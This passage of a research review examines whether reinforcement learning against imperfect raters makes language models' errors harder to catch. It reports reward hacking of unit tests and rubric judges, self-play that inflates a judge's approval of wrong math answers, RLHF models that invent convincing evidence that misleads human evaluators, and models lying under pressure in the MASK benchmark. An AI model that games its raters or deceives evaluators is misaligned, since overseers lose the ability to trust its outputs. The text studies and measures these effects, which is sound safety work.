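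| Wrongly rewarded share of rewarded programs, first and last quarter of training (Qwen) | 14.5% and 15.2% | Preregistered |
| Match between the audit and where wrong reward fell (Qwen) | Rank correlation 0.80 | Preregistered |
| Same match in the other two families | 0.81 and 0.70 | Preregistered |
| Growth in runs of 800 steps (DeepSeek and Llama) | None detected | Preregistered |
| Wrongly rewarded programs that were definitely wrong (Qwen) | 48% (95% interval 36% to 61%) | Exploratory |
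| Characteristic wrong outputs already present before training | 9 of 11 tasks | Exploratory |

The leaky arm earned 8.37 points more training reward than the hardened arm and did almost equally well on new tasks. But both arms learned little, gaining less than three points on new tasks of the same kind and less than two on a second benchmark. The upper limit on the damage from the leaky tests, 0.75 points, is about a third of that gain, so the result doesn't show that the damage was trivial compared with what the models learned.

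The best evidence in the experiment for selective removal is that training left the pooled uncaught share at about 15%. Before training, 15.3% of the starting model's passing programs failed the larger suite. Training could have raised this share, because in 12% to 14% of the groups of eight answers that included a passing program, every passing program was wrongly rewarded, and the whole push toward acceptance went to those programs.

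Zhang also checked whether training had changed the kind of mistakes the models made. On 11 tasks, a characteristic wrong output kept earning reward. Zhang sampled new programs from the three untrained models and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' wrongly rewarded programs. The count was 7 or 10 under other ways of averaging the three model families. On every task, the output was less common among all the untrained models' programs, before filtering, than after training. Both results are expected if training selectively removed the errors that the original tests could catch.

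The control is weaker than it looks, because several of the 11 tasks have little to do with wrong code. On one of the two exceptions, the characteristic output rose from 50% to 94.5% of the wrongly rewarded programs. That task is to remove names that begin with a lowercase letter, and Zhang judged the supposedly wrong programs acceptable because the larger suite enforces a condition missing from the task. On four more of the 11 tasks, most failures came from faults in the larger suite, cases that the task leaves undefined, or correct programs that ran too slowly. The untrained models matched or exceeded the trained rate on five of the remaining six tasks.

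The control also compares only the mix of wrong outputs, which would have stayed the same if training had doubled every wrong program's frequency relative to correct ones. The evidence against such growth therefore comes from the flat trend.

The experiment also could not have detected errors moving to places that neither test suite checks, because Zhang's data counts any program that passes both suites as correct. Of the programs rewarded in the hardened arm, 1.4% failed the original tests, so that arm's tests were not strictly harder to pass. A search for signs of deliberate cheating, such as code that special-cases the tests, found none in any family.

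On held-out tasks that the audit flagged as leaky, the Qwen model did 1.60 points worse after training on the leaky tests than after training on the hardened ones. This is weak evidence of a problem, because five of the 47 tasks account for 60% of the difference, and the DeepSeek model did 1.39 points better after training on the leaky tests. Zhang labeled the result exploratory and drew no causal conclusion.

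### Twice as many steps

Because 400 steps may be too few for a model to learn to exploit the tests, Zhang preregistered a second set of runs with 800 steps, using the DeepSeek and Llama models with three seeds per arm. To conclude that exploitation was growing, Zhang required that the share of groups in which only wrong programs passed rise during training, that it be higher in the second half than in the first, and that at least one other measure support the finding. None of the three conditions held.

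The DeepSeek runs provide stronger evidence than the Llama runs. The DeepSeek runs had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps, and the observed trend was close to zero. The Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of four points over the whole run. All the runs reused the same 250 training tasks, so they can't show whether other tasks would give the policy more to exploit.

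Learning was also slow in the longer runs, where the share of programs that passed both suites rose by about 0.75 points per 100 steps for DeepSeek and 1.26 for Llama. When the policy changes this slowly, the odds between accepted outputs have little chance to drift, so a flat trend in these runs is weaker evidence than one in a run that changed the model substantially.

### A model trained on its own verdicts

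*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a very different trend. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school math questions for two rounds. In each round, the model answered 128 training questions four times each and judged its own answers without seeing an answer key. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected for the same question. Zhou scored the results against an answer key that was not used in training.

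Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low, by requiring short structured replies with reasoning mode turned off, so that training would have plenty of errors to act on. On 1,319 new questions, averaged over three seeds, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% before training to 93.8% after, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In the seed that Zhou reports in most detail, the false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%.

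When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the key, with the same algorithm and data, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO. The gap can't exceed the error rate, because the judge can overrate only wrong answers, and it was much smaller where the model made fewer mistakes. With full reasoning, accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was 8.6 points, compared with 73.5 points in the restricted format.

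Zhou concludes that self-play makes the model's errors more convincing. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers. A Llama judge's false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. On 117 of the 255 questions where three judges from different families all began to accept a wrong answer, none of them had accepted the starting model's answer. Any selection for plausible answers would be expected to favor errors that fool several judges, whether it removes checkable errors or produces more convincing ones. Such errors don't look aimed at one rater's particular blind spot.

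### What filtering predicts for the same model

The published figures allow a rough test of whether filtering is enough. Of the starting model's answers, 20.9% were right. Its judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers and 65.1% of the wrong ones, so accepted right answers made up 20.2% of all answers (0.209 × 0.964) and accepted wrong ones made up 51.5% (0.791 × 0.651). If only the accepted answers are kept, 28% of them are right (20.2 out of 71.7).

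| | Starting model | Pooled filtering | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Right answers | 20.9% | 28.1% | 20.2% |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 71.9% | 71.9% | About 79% |

The filtering was incomplete, since the judge still rejected 6% of answers at the end of training. Allowing for this lowers the predicted accuracy to about 26.5%, still six points above the 20.2% that Zhou observed. Taken at face value, the shortfall means that the ratio of uncaught errors to correct answers rose during training, as it would under untargeted growth or strategic placement.

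But the calculation pools all the questions, which can create this kind of shortfall by itself, as the earlier example of one easy and one hard prompt showed. Suppose the starting model always answers the same 20.9% of the questions correctly and always gets the others wrong. Filtering each question separately can't change the accuracy, because no question has both right and wrong answers to choose between. The judge's pass rate and false-positive rate would still rise to 100%. This would be the same pattern that Zhou reports, with no growth on any question.

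The real model presumably falls between this extreme and the pooled calculation, which amounts to assuming that every question is equally hard. The small gain from rewarding answers that match the answer key suggests that the model may be close to the extreme. If many questions had produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, rewarding the right ones might have raised accuracy by much more than three points. But the training questions were different from the test questions, and a convincing style may transfer to new questions more easily than the ability to solve them. In that case the small gain is weak evidence of how mixed the answers were.

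A second experiment by Zhou shows how large the pooling error can be. Zhou drew 16 programs from an untrained Qwen3-1.7B for each of 120 programming problems, had the model judge them, and picked one it accepted. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 points with one program to 59 points with 16. The picked programs passed hidden unit tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single draw. Zhou also found a 35-point gap on 30 competition math problems with another model.

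The same pooled calculation predicts that about 46% of the programming model's accepted programs are right. But the judge accepted about 88% of the programs that best-of-16 picked, so at most a third of those accepted programs can have been right. Nobody had trained this model, so growth can't explain the difference of 13 points or more. Pooling can therefore produce a shortfall much larger than the six points in the math experiment.

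Zhang cites the best-of-*N* result as evidence for selection over learned exploitation. The result shows that selection alone can produce a wide gap between approval and accuracy. But Zhou trained on grade-school math and ran best-of-*N* on code and competition problems, so the result doesn't show that selection explains the trained math model's behavior.

Per-question data would settle the matter with modest effort. A researcher could draw 64 answers to each of the 1,319 test questions from the starting model, score them with the original judge and the answer key, and calculate the share of accepted answers that are right for each question. The average of those shares is the accuracy expected from filtering. A result near 21% would mean removal is enough to explain the flat accuracy, and a result near 28% would mean uncaught errors grew. With this many questions, the standard error would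 be about one point, so the two results would be easy to tell apart.

### Seeds that went different ways

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B and five seeds. In three runs, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points and its false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The answers also grew longer, and the proportion that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Neither the pass rate nor the false-positive rate rose in the other two runs. Accuracy stayed near 24% in all five.

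This split looks like what a chance discovery would produce, but it doesn't rule out removal. The test applies to seeds that reach the same acceptance rate, and the two unaffected runs never raised theirs. DPO may have changed the model too little in those runs for selection to have an effect. The split does show that a developer who trains only once has a fair chance of missing the problem.

### A judge that answers first

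Working alone with reasoning enabled, the same Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so the judge's mistakes didn't come from an inability to solve them. When told to recompute the answer and to reject when uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers. When Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted a candidate answer as accepted only if it matched the judge's, the false-positive rate fell to 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate answer both times, so Zhou attributes the errors to the judge anchoring on it.

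A judge that commits to its own answer independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate, here about 7%. If developers see a false-positive rate above the judge's error rate on the same problems, the candidate answers must be influencing the judge.

Zhou then trained a second copy of the model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. Across three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and accuracy stayed about the same. This is the stricter-rater test from the table above, but it can't show whether the model would shift its errors to places the judge misses, because this judge missed almost none. A judge that catches two thirds of the errors would be a better test of placement.

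Having the judge answer first helps only if it can solve the problem. On the programming problems, this cut the best-of-16 gap from 38 to 23 points with an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 59 to 64 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The method also requires an answer that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays, medical advice and most tasks developers use judges for.

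### Wrong credit under rubrics

Developers often score such open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model, the rater, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it credits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions, in two sets of runs that differed only in the rater. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

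Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the rater since the previous check that all three panel judges rejected. Under the weak rater, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under the strong rater, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak medical rater as the 7-billion-parameter model.

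The wrong share of new credits can rise even when wrong credits don't arrive any faster. If the rater gives four wrong credits in every period while real improvements fall from six per period to two as the model runs out of easy gains, the wrong share rises from 40% to 67%, close to the medical result. So this measure alone can't establish that uncaught errors have grown relative to correct answers.

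The scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, are harder to explain this way. Under the weak rater, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas under the strong rater it was still improving at the end. If real gains had only run out, the score would have levelled off instead of falling. The model got worse while its reward kept rising. This fits untargeted growth under graded scores, because an answer that collects several undeserved credits can outscore a better answer.

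Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The most common cause, at 33%, was that the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. The second most common, at 21%, was that the answer was on topic but didn't make the required claim. The mixture of causes barely changed during training. A policy that targeted the rater's weakest points might be expected to change it, so this is slight evidence against strategic placement. But the mixture was also nearly the same under the strong rater, which made about a seventh as many mistakes, so it may reflect how language models grade rubrics more than anything the policy learned.

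The researchers also found a signal that tracks quality without a panel. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the same policy would be to write those answers without the rubric. As the difference shrank, the panel's scores rose, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 within each run. Under the weak rater, the signal and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, while the training reward kept climbing. The proof by Moya and colleagues also covers signals computed from the policy's own probabilities, so although this signal tracked quality in these runs, the probabilities alone can't guarantee that such a signal will.

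Even a perfect rater would miss whatever the rubric leaves out. Under the strong rater, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but Gupta and Joshi report that judges without it preferred the starting model on 78% of prompts. Scores rose mostly for completeness, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. False claims that no criterion mentions have a checkability of zero, and longer answers have room for more of them.

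### Scale, length and the type of rater

Model size explains little of the difference between these results. Zhou's self-play inflated the judge's pass rate for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest of these is close in size to the models in which Zhang saw no growth. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same rise at three sizes.

Length of training doesn't explain it either. Zhang saw no growth in 800 steps, while Zhou's self-play used at most 96 optimizer steps per round. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CHERRL, a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in a judge and watch how a model learns to exploit them. In the planted-bias experiment mentioned earlier, exploitation could take as long as 478 steps, and Gupta and Joshi report that it came later when the bias was less related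 to the task. A run of 400 steps could miss some late exploitation, but Zhang's longer runs would probably have caught most of it.

| Study | Policy size (parameters) | Rater | Wrongly accepted outputs during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1 to 1.5 billion | About three tests per task | Flat, near 15% of rewarded programs |
| Zhou | 4 billion | The model itself | False-positive rate rose from 65% to 91% |
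| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7 to 32 billion | Weak rubric judge (medical) | Wrong share of new credits rose from 39% to about 65% |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7 billion | Strong rubric judge (medical) | Wrong share of new credits stayed at 15% to 21% |

The type of rater is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the rater and found a rise in one case but not the other, which is the closest thing here to a controlled test. Language-model judges tend to have weaknesses that apply across many prompts, such as crediting an answer for being on topic, whereas no single trick works across tasks in Zhang's test suites.

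Whether a weakness carries over between prompts may matter more than whether the rater is a program or a language model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues in which models had to infer a logical rule from labeled examples, but a program checked only the labels that the rule predicted. Models learned to list the labels instead of stating a rule. Training reward and true performance began to diverge at around step 250. The checker made no random mistakes, but it had one weakness that the models could exploit in the same way on every problem.

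Task length could matter as well, but none of these experiments varied it. Zhang's exercises need only a few lines of code. Zhang cites SpecBench, a 2026 study of coding agents by Zhao and colleagues, in which the gap between passing the visible checks and meeting the full specification widened by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. A longer program has more places that a weak test suite doesn't cover, so the flat trend on short exercises may not hold for the software that agents now write.

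## The human-rater study and the dispute over it

The comparisons in the previous section used programs and language models to decide which errors a rater would catch. Wen and colleagues instead hired people to judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF, and checked their verdicts against answer keys. Their study is the most direct human evidence that feedback training makes wrong answers harder to catch, but a later re-examination of their code found faults in the training that change what the result means.

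### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it, and the output counted as correct if the choice was right. The second task used APPS, a set of hard programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in the benchmark for that problem.

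The researchers started with a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 531 worked answers, and a DeepSeek coding model of the same size, fine-tuned on 2,148 reference programs. They trained two policies on the reading task, each with its own reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies to their own prompts.

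For programming, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the two that the most programs from the starting model passed. The researchers chose this rule because their evaluators also wrote only a few simple tests. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

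Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. They covered 250 questions per task. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which model had written an output. Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

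### Approval without correctness

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

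Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the study as an example, puts the change in the second row at −1.8 points. It treats this as a sudden leap to a new, persuasive style, but comparing two endpoints can't show whether the change was sudden.

Wen and colleagues report that false-positive rates rose by 24.1% on reading and 18.3% on programming. These are percentage-point increases, from the first and third rows. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong answers 59% more often on reading and wrong programs 62% more often.

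Both figures cover only questions that the starting model and the trained model each got wrong, so a shift toward harder questions can't explain the rise. The reading task has only two options, so the two models must have picked the same wrong one, and the evaluators were comparing arguments for the same false answer.

About 100 questions per comparison met the condition. If one evaluator judged each output, the standard error on the difference is about seven points, so the effect is probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Carelessness doesn't explain the effect either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both models. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

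The evaluators' comments show that both models invented evidence. The starting model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained model produced statistics and quotations that evaluators found authoritative. The starting model also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for its choice and made subtler mistakes in causal reasoning.

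In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators who couldn't follow the logic fell back on running tests. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write.

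As a control, they also trained the same models with a perfect reward, using the answer key for reading and the full test suite for programming, and had people judge outputs on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while the false-positive rate rose much less than before. The imperfect reward therefore caused most of the earlier increase. But selective removal, untargeted growth and strategic placement all depend on an imperfect reward, so this control doesn't distinguish between them.

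### Questions the policy could not answer

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in the ICLR 2026 blog track, began as an attempt to build on the study. When they ran the study's code on the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, they reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. However, in each run the trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model supplied with the code already chose B 88.5% of the time.

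The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o classified 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions as having become unanswerable. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the policy's output, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it against the passage.

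These figures leave little room for the policy to improve. A model that answered every answerable validation question correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 57%, compared with the starting model's 52%. Clues in the wording of the questions might raise that score slightly.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before choosing an option and rewrote the reward model's prompt. After these changes, accuracy rose with reward, from 49% to 72%, and the gap between reward and correctness that they had reproduced disappeared.

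To see which change mattered, the researchers went back to the shortened passages but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to be right. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new model or the new prompts had removed that part of the effect. They didn't test the two separately.

This re-examination covers one of the three settings, includes no human evaluators, and tests a different quantity from the original study's main finding. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and nobody has measured whether people catch them more or less often than the starting model's. As the worked example showed, selective removal raises both correctness and the false-positive rate, so the remaining errors could still be harder to catch even if accuracy improves after the repair.

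The critique of the programming task is weaker. The code cut off the problem description in 30% to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain a programming policy with these limits removed. In the forum version of the critique (2025), they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the programming result.

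### The original authors' reply

The forum version also contains a reply from the original authors, who stand by their claim. They describe the study as a *model organism*, an artificial setup built to study a behavior, and say they designed the flaws in the reward but not the deception of people. They didn't prompt the model to deceive, fine-tune it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They argue that if any exploitable reward made the resulting behavior intentional, behavior learned from ordinary reward models built from human preferences would also count as intentional.

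They also defend the setup as realistic. Cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long article.

The reply is convincing on intention, since the reward model learned from people's preferences and the evaluators whom the trained model misled had no part in its training. It is less convincing on realism. The original paper called its pipeline standard and mentioned neither the shortened passages nor the reward model's missing text. Evaluators with three minutes and the passage can look up at least some claims, whereas a reward model without the passage has no text to check them against. The earlier human judges whose verdicts trained one of the reward models had also lacked the full passage, but they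 had help that this reward model didn't, such as a tool that verified quotations.

Neither side's position on intention does much to explain how the errors arose. The policy mostly couldn't know the answer and the rater couldn't check it, which is an extreme case of low checkability. The study shows what training produces under those conditions, but not how much of this would appear in a pipeline where the policy could learn to answer correctly.

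### How much filtering explains

On the reading task, selective removal predicts most of the reported pattern. The reward model had no access to the passage, so it scored convincing arguments higher whether their answers were right or wrong. Removing the unconvincing arguments raises rater approval but leaves accuracy near chance. If a policy nearly always picks B on a question whose answer is A, training has almost no correct answers to reinforce, and nearly everything the rater accepts is an uncaught error, both before and after training.

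Removal can also produce the rise in false-positive rates. If evaluators accept a fraction *f* of the starting model's wrong outputs, and training removes a fraction *s* of the wrong outputs they would have caught, the new rate is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)).

To raise the evaluators' false positive rate on reading from 41.0% to 65.1%, training would have to remove about 63% of the errors the evaluators would have caught. The figure is also 63% in the Chatbot Arena setting, and it is 54% in the programming setting. Uncaught errors don't have to become more common relative to correct answers. The qualitative changes also fit selective removal, since a filter would discard self-contradicting arguments and programs that crash on simple inputs.

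Filtering doesn't predict the drift toward a single letter. The reward model couldn't tell which option was right, so filtering gives B no reason to gain on A. If the pooled shares hold on each question, the odds of B against A rose from about 8 to 1 to at least 50 to 1 in the runs that settled on B. This increases uncaught errors relative to correct answers on questions whose answer is A and decreases them on questions whose answer is B, so the drift is untargeted and doesn't change overall accuracy. Gradient flow tends to amplify whichever accepted answer is already more common, which could explain the runs that settled on B but not the ones that settled on A, if they began from the same starting model.

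The near-flat correctness on programming is harder to explain by selective removal. A correct program passes every test, including the two simplest, so training never penalized one. Filtering should therefore raise correctness on any problem where the starting model writes both correct programs and programs that fail the simple tests. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at 35%. If all problems were equally hard and training removed 54% of the catchable errors, accuracy would have risen to about 47%, but it barely rose.

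The calculation pools all problems, however, so as with Zhou's results, the shortfall could arise because the model always solves some problems and never solves the others. In the perfect-reward control, training on the full test suite did raise correctness, which could happen only if the model sometimes wrote correct programs for problems it didn't always solve. This suggests that the programming problems didn't all fall into those two groups, so removal should have produced some gain. Uncaught errors may have become more common relative to correct programs, or the policy may have learned to pass simple tests on the training problems in a way that carried over to new ones better than correctness did.

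Filtering doesn't obviously predict less readable code either, because the reward depended only on running the programs, not on their readability. For the same reason, the policy can't have learned that confusing code gets past human reviewers. A more mundane possible explanation is the 384-token limit, since a long program with many helper functions would be cut off and fail its tests.

The published example programs don't settle whether the model gave up real quality to pass simple tests. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote. Of four such pairs with published figures, the trained model's program passed fewer benchmark tests in two and more in two.

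None of the training tested for strategic placement, because each policy faced one kind of rater throughout and the prompt never indicated what that rater would check.

### Two missing controls

Existing data could answer part of the question. The evaluators judged many wrong programs from the starting model, and some of those must have passed the two simplest tests. Removing every program that fails those tests would leave these as the only wrong ones. If evaluators accepted about 48% of them or more, removal alone can account for the false-positive rate after training. If they accepted far fewer, the trained model's errors are more convincing than the starting model's errors that pass the same tests. The sample would be small, probably a few dozen programs.

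A cleaner test would show the same evaluators best-of-*N* outputs from the starting model, mixed with the trained model's outputs and unlabeled. For reading, the researchers would raise *N* until the average reward matched the trained policy's. For programming, they would sample programs until one passed the two simplest tests. At the study's time limits, judging 250 more outputs per task would take 12.5 hours for reading and about 42 hours for programming, compared with roughly 150 hours for the original study. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) used a similar design for image generators, hiding a trained model's images among an untrained model's successes in up to 1,024 tries.

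The other missing control is correctness on each prompt. A researcher could draw 64 programs per problem from both models and run them through the full test suite and the two simplest tests. Without needing human evaluators, this would show whether wrong programs that pass the simple tests became more common relative to correct ones.

That comparison depends on the sampling settings. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which used AI judges, training made two policies 13 and 23 points more accurate when the researchers sampled answers at random. The policies' *greedy* answers, which take the most likely next token at every step, improved by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, within the margin of error. Training had mostly concentrated the samples on answers the models already favored. In one configuration, a judge's acceptance of greedy answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%. Researchers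 would need to report both kinds of accuracy to avoid mistaking this concentration for new skill.

### Later studies with people

No later study appears to have repeated the measurement on text or code, comparing how many wrong outputs people catch from a model before and after feedback training. The closest is the study by Pang and colleagues discussed earlier, which used descriptions of images. Other work since 2025 measures what people prefer, how satisfied they are or what they come to believe.

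In *Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning* (2025), eight programmers compared 100 pairs of working programs, one from a DeepSeek coding model and one from the same model after preference training. They favored the trained model in 78.9% of pairs and the original in 13.3%. The trained model may well have written better code, but a preference test alone can't distinguish better code from code that looks better. In the earlier study, evaluators also approved that study's trained model's programs more often, even though their correctness had barely improved.

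*RLHS* (2025) comes closer, because its participants rated a shopping assistant twice, once right after deciding whether to buy and again after learning how the purchase would have turned out. A model trained on immediate feedback scored slightly higher on the first rating, but satisfaction with it fell once participants knew the outcome. At the first rating, buyers had almost no way to check a false claim about the product. The study compares two trained models, though, with ten participants per model in each scenario, and has no untrained baseline, so it can't show how much of the disappointment came from training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, top satisfaction ratings became more common, and so did empty rhetoric and unverified claims in a shopping benchmark, but the study scored the answers and didn't measure which false claims people noticed.

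The largest human experiment is on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that where extra training made a model more persuasive, it also tended to make the model's claims less accurate. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the method was best-of sampling, in which one model produces several replies and a second model chooses among them. If so, selection among a fixed model's replies can lower accuracy without the model learning any strategy. However, the participants reported their beliefs and didn't try to spot errors.

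Reinforcement learning for persuasion can change a model more than mild selection would. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a policy that argued court cases to a stubborn simulated listener invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 steps. Under a pass-or-fail filter, the average could rise sixfold only if the rater accepted at most a sixth of the starting model's games. The actual reward depended on how far the listener's belief moved, so the comparable limit comes from best-of-*N* selection, which could produce a sixfold rise only if *N* were at least six. Selection that strong is possible, and the experiment doesn't show whether the policy learned anything beyond what selection would have produced.

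## Testing whether the model knows its surviving errors are wrong

Counting errors before and after training shows how many survive, but not whether the model had the information to avoid them. A model may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or it may give an answer that it would contradict if asked plainly. Researchers can try to tell these cases apart by asking the model the same question in a separate conversation, or by reading its internal states, and counting how many of its uncaught errors it recognizes as wrong. Here, recognizing an error means only that the model's separate answer contradicts it.

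### Counting recognized errors

Selective removal discards caught errors and scales up the rest in proportion, so the model recognizes the same fraction of its uncaught errors as before. Relocation turns caught errors into uncaught ones, and the model may recognize those at a different rate.

In the worked example, 70 of the starting model's 100 answers are correct, 20 are caught errors and 10 are uncaught errors. Suppose the model recognizes 3 of the 10 uncaught errors and 12 of the 20 caught ones. The table assumes that when a caught error becomes uncaught, it stays as recognizable to the model as before.

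| | Uncaught errors per 100 answers | Recognized | Recognized fraction | Uncaught share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10 | 3 | 30% | 12.5% |
| After removal alone | 12.5 | 3.75 | 30% | 12.5% |
| After growth that affects all uncaught errors equally | 30 | 9 | 30% | 30% |
| After full relocation | 30 | 15 | 50% | 30% |

If training relocates only 5 of the caught errors, 3 of which the model recognizes as wrong, and removes the other 15, the model recognizes 6 of every 15 uncaught errors, or 40%.

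The test has no power when the starting model recognizes the same fraction of caught errors as of missed errors. If the model recognizes 6 of the 20 caught errors instead of 12, it recognizes 9 of 30 after full relocation, the same 30% as after removal. A researcher should therefore measure both fractions on the starting model before testing the trained one. They will often differ, because an error that is easy for the rater to spot is probably easier for the model to spot too.

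Training may make some errors more common than others. If the rater scores confident claims higher, and the model would contradict many of those claims when asked separately, the fraction of errors the model recognizes as wrong rises without any strategic placement. A rise on a given prompt therefore rules out pure removal but is consistent with both growth in errors and strategic placement. An unchanged fraction doesn't rule out placement, because a policy can skip work where checks are rare without recognizing that a particular answer is wrong.

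### How the question affects the count

The fraction of its errors that a model recognizes depends heavily on how the researcher asks. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the same model, acting as a judge, recognizes 28% of the trained model's errors when it reads the answer first and nearly 99% when it has to answer the question first. Asking the question again without showing the earlier answer better measures what the model knows.

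Training can change how well the model judges errors as well as which errors it makes. A researcher can control for this by having the starting model and the trained model each assess both sets of errors.

Pooling prompts causes the same problem here as before. Suppose the starting model's answers to one prompt are 80% correct, 10% caught errors and 10% uncaught errors, and it recognizes 60% of the uncaught errors as wrong. On a harder prompt, the split is 5/75/20 and it recognizes 20% of the uncaught errors. Across both prompts, it recognizes 33% of its uncaught errors. After filtering, most of the uncaught errors come from the harder prompt, so the pooled rate falls to 25% even though the rate on each prompt is unchanged.

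An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 50% at the 5% significance level requires about 90 uncaught errors from each model. If the starting model makes 10 uncaught errors per 100 answers, a researcher would have to label about 900 of its answers.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, using 1,500 examples that each concern one checkable fact. A "pressure" prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by requesting a press statement that the truth would undermine. The researchers also ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief. A language model identifies the position each reply takes, and a program compares the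 positions. The researchers count a statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and count the belief as inaccurate if it contradicts the truth.

Repeating the questions matters because a model that guesses between two options will contradict its own error half the time. Three independent guesses will all contradict it only one time in eight.

Ren and colleagues list lying rates for models from early 2025, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Many tests of truthfulness would miss the lower honesty because they score only whether the answer is right.

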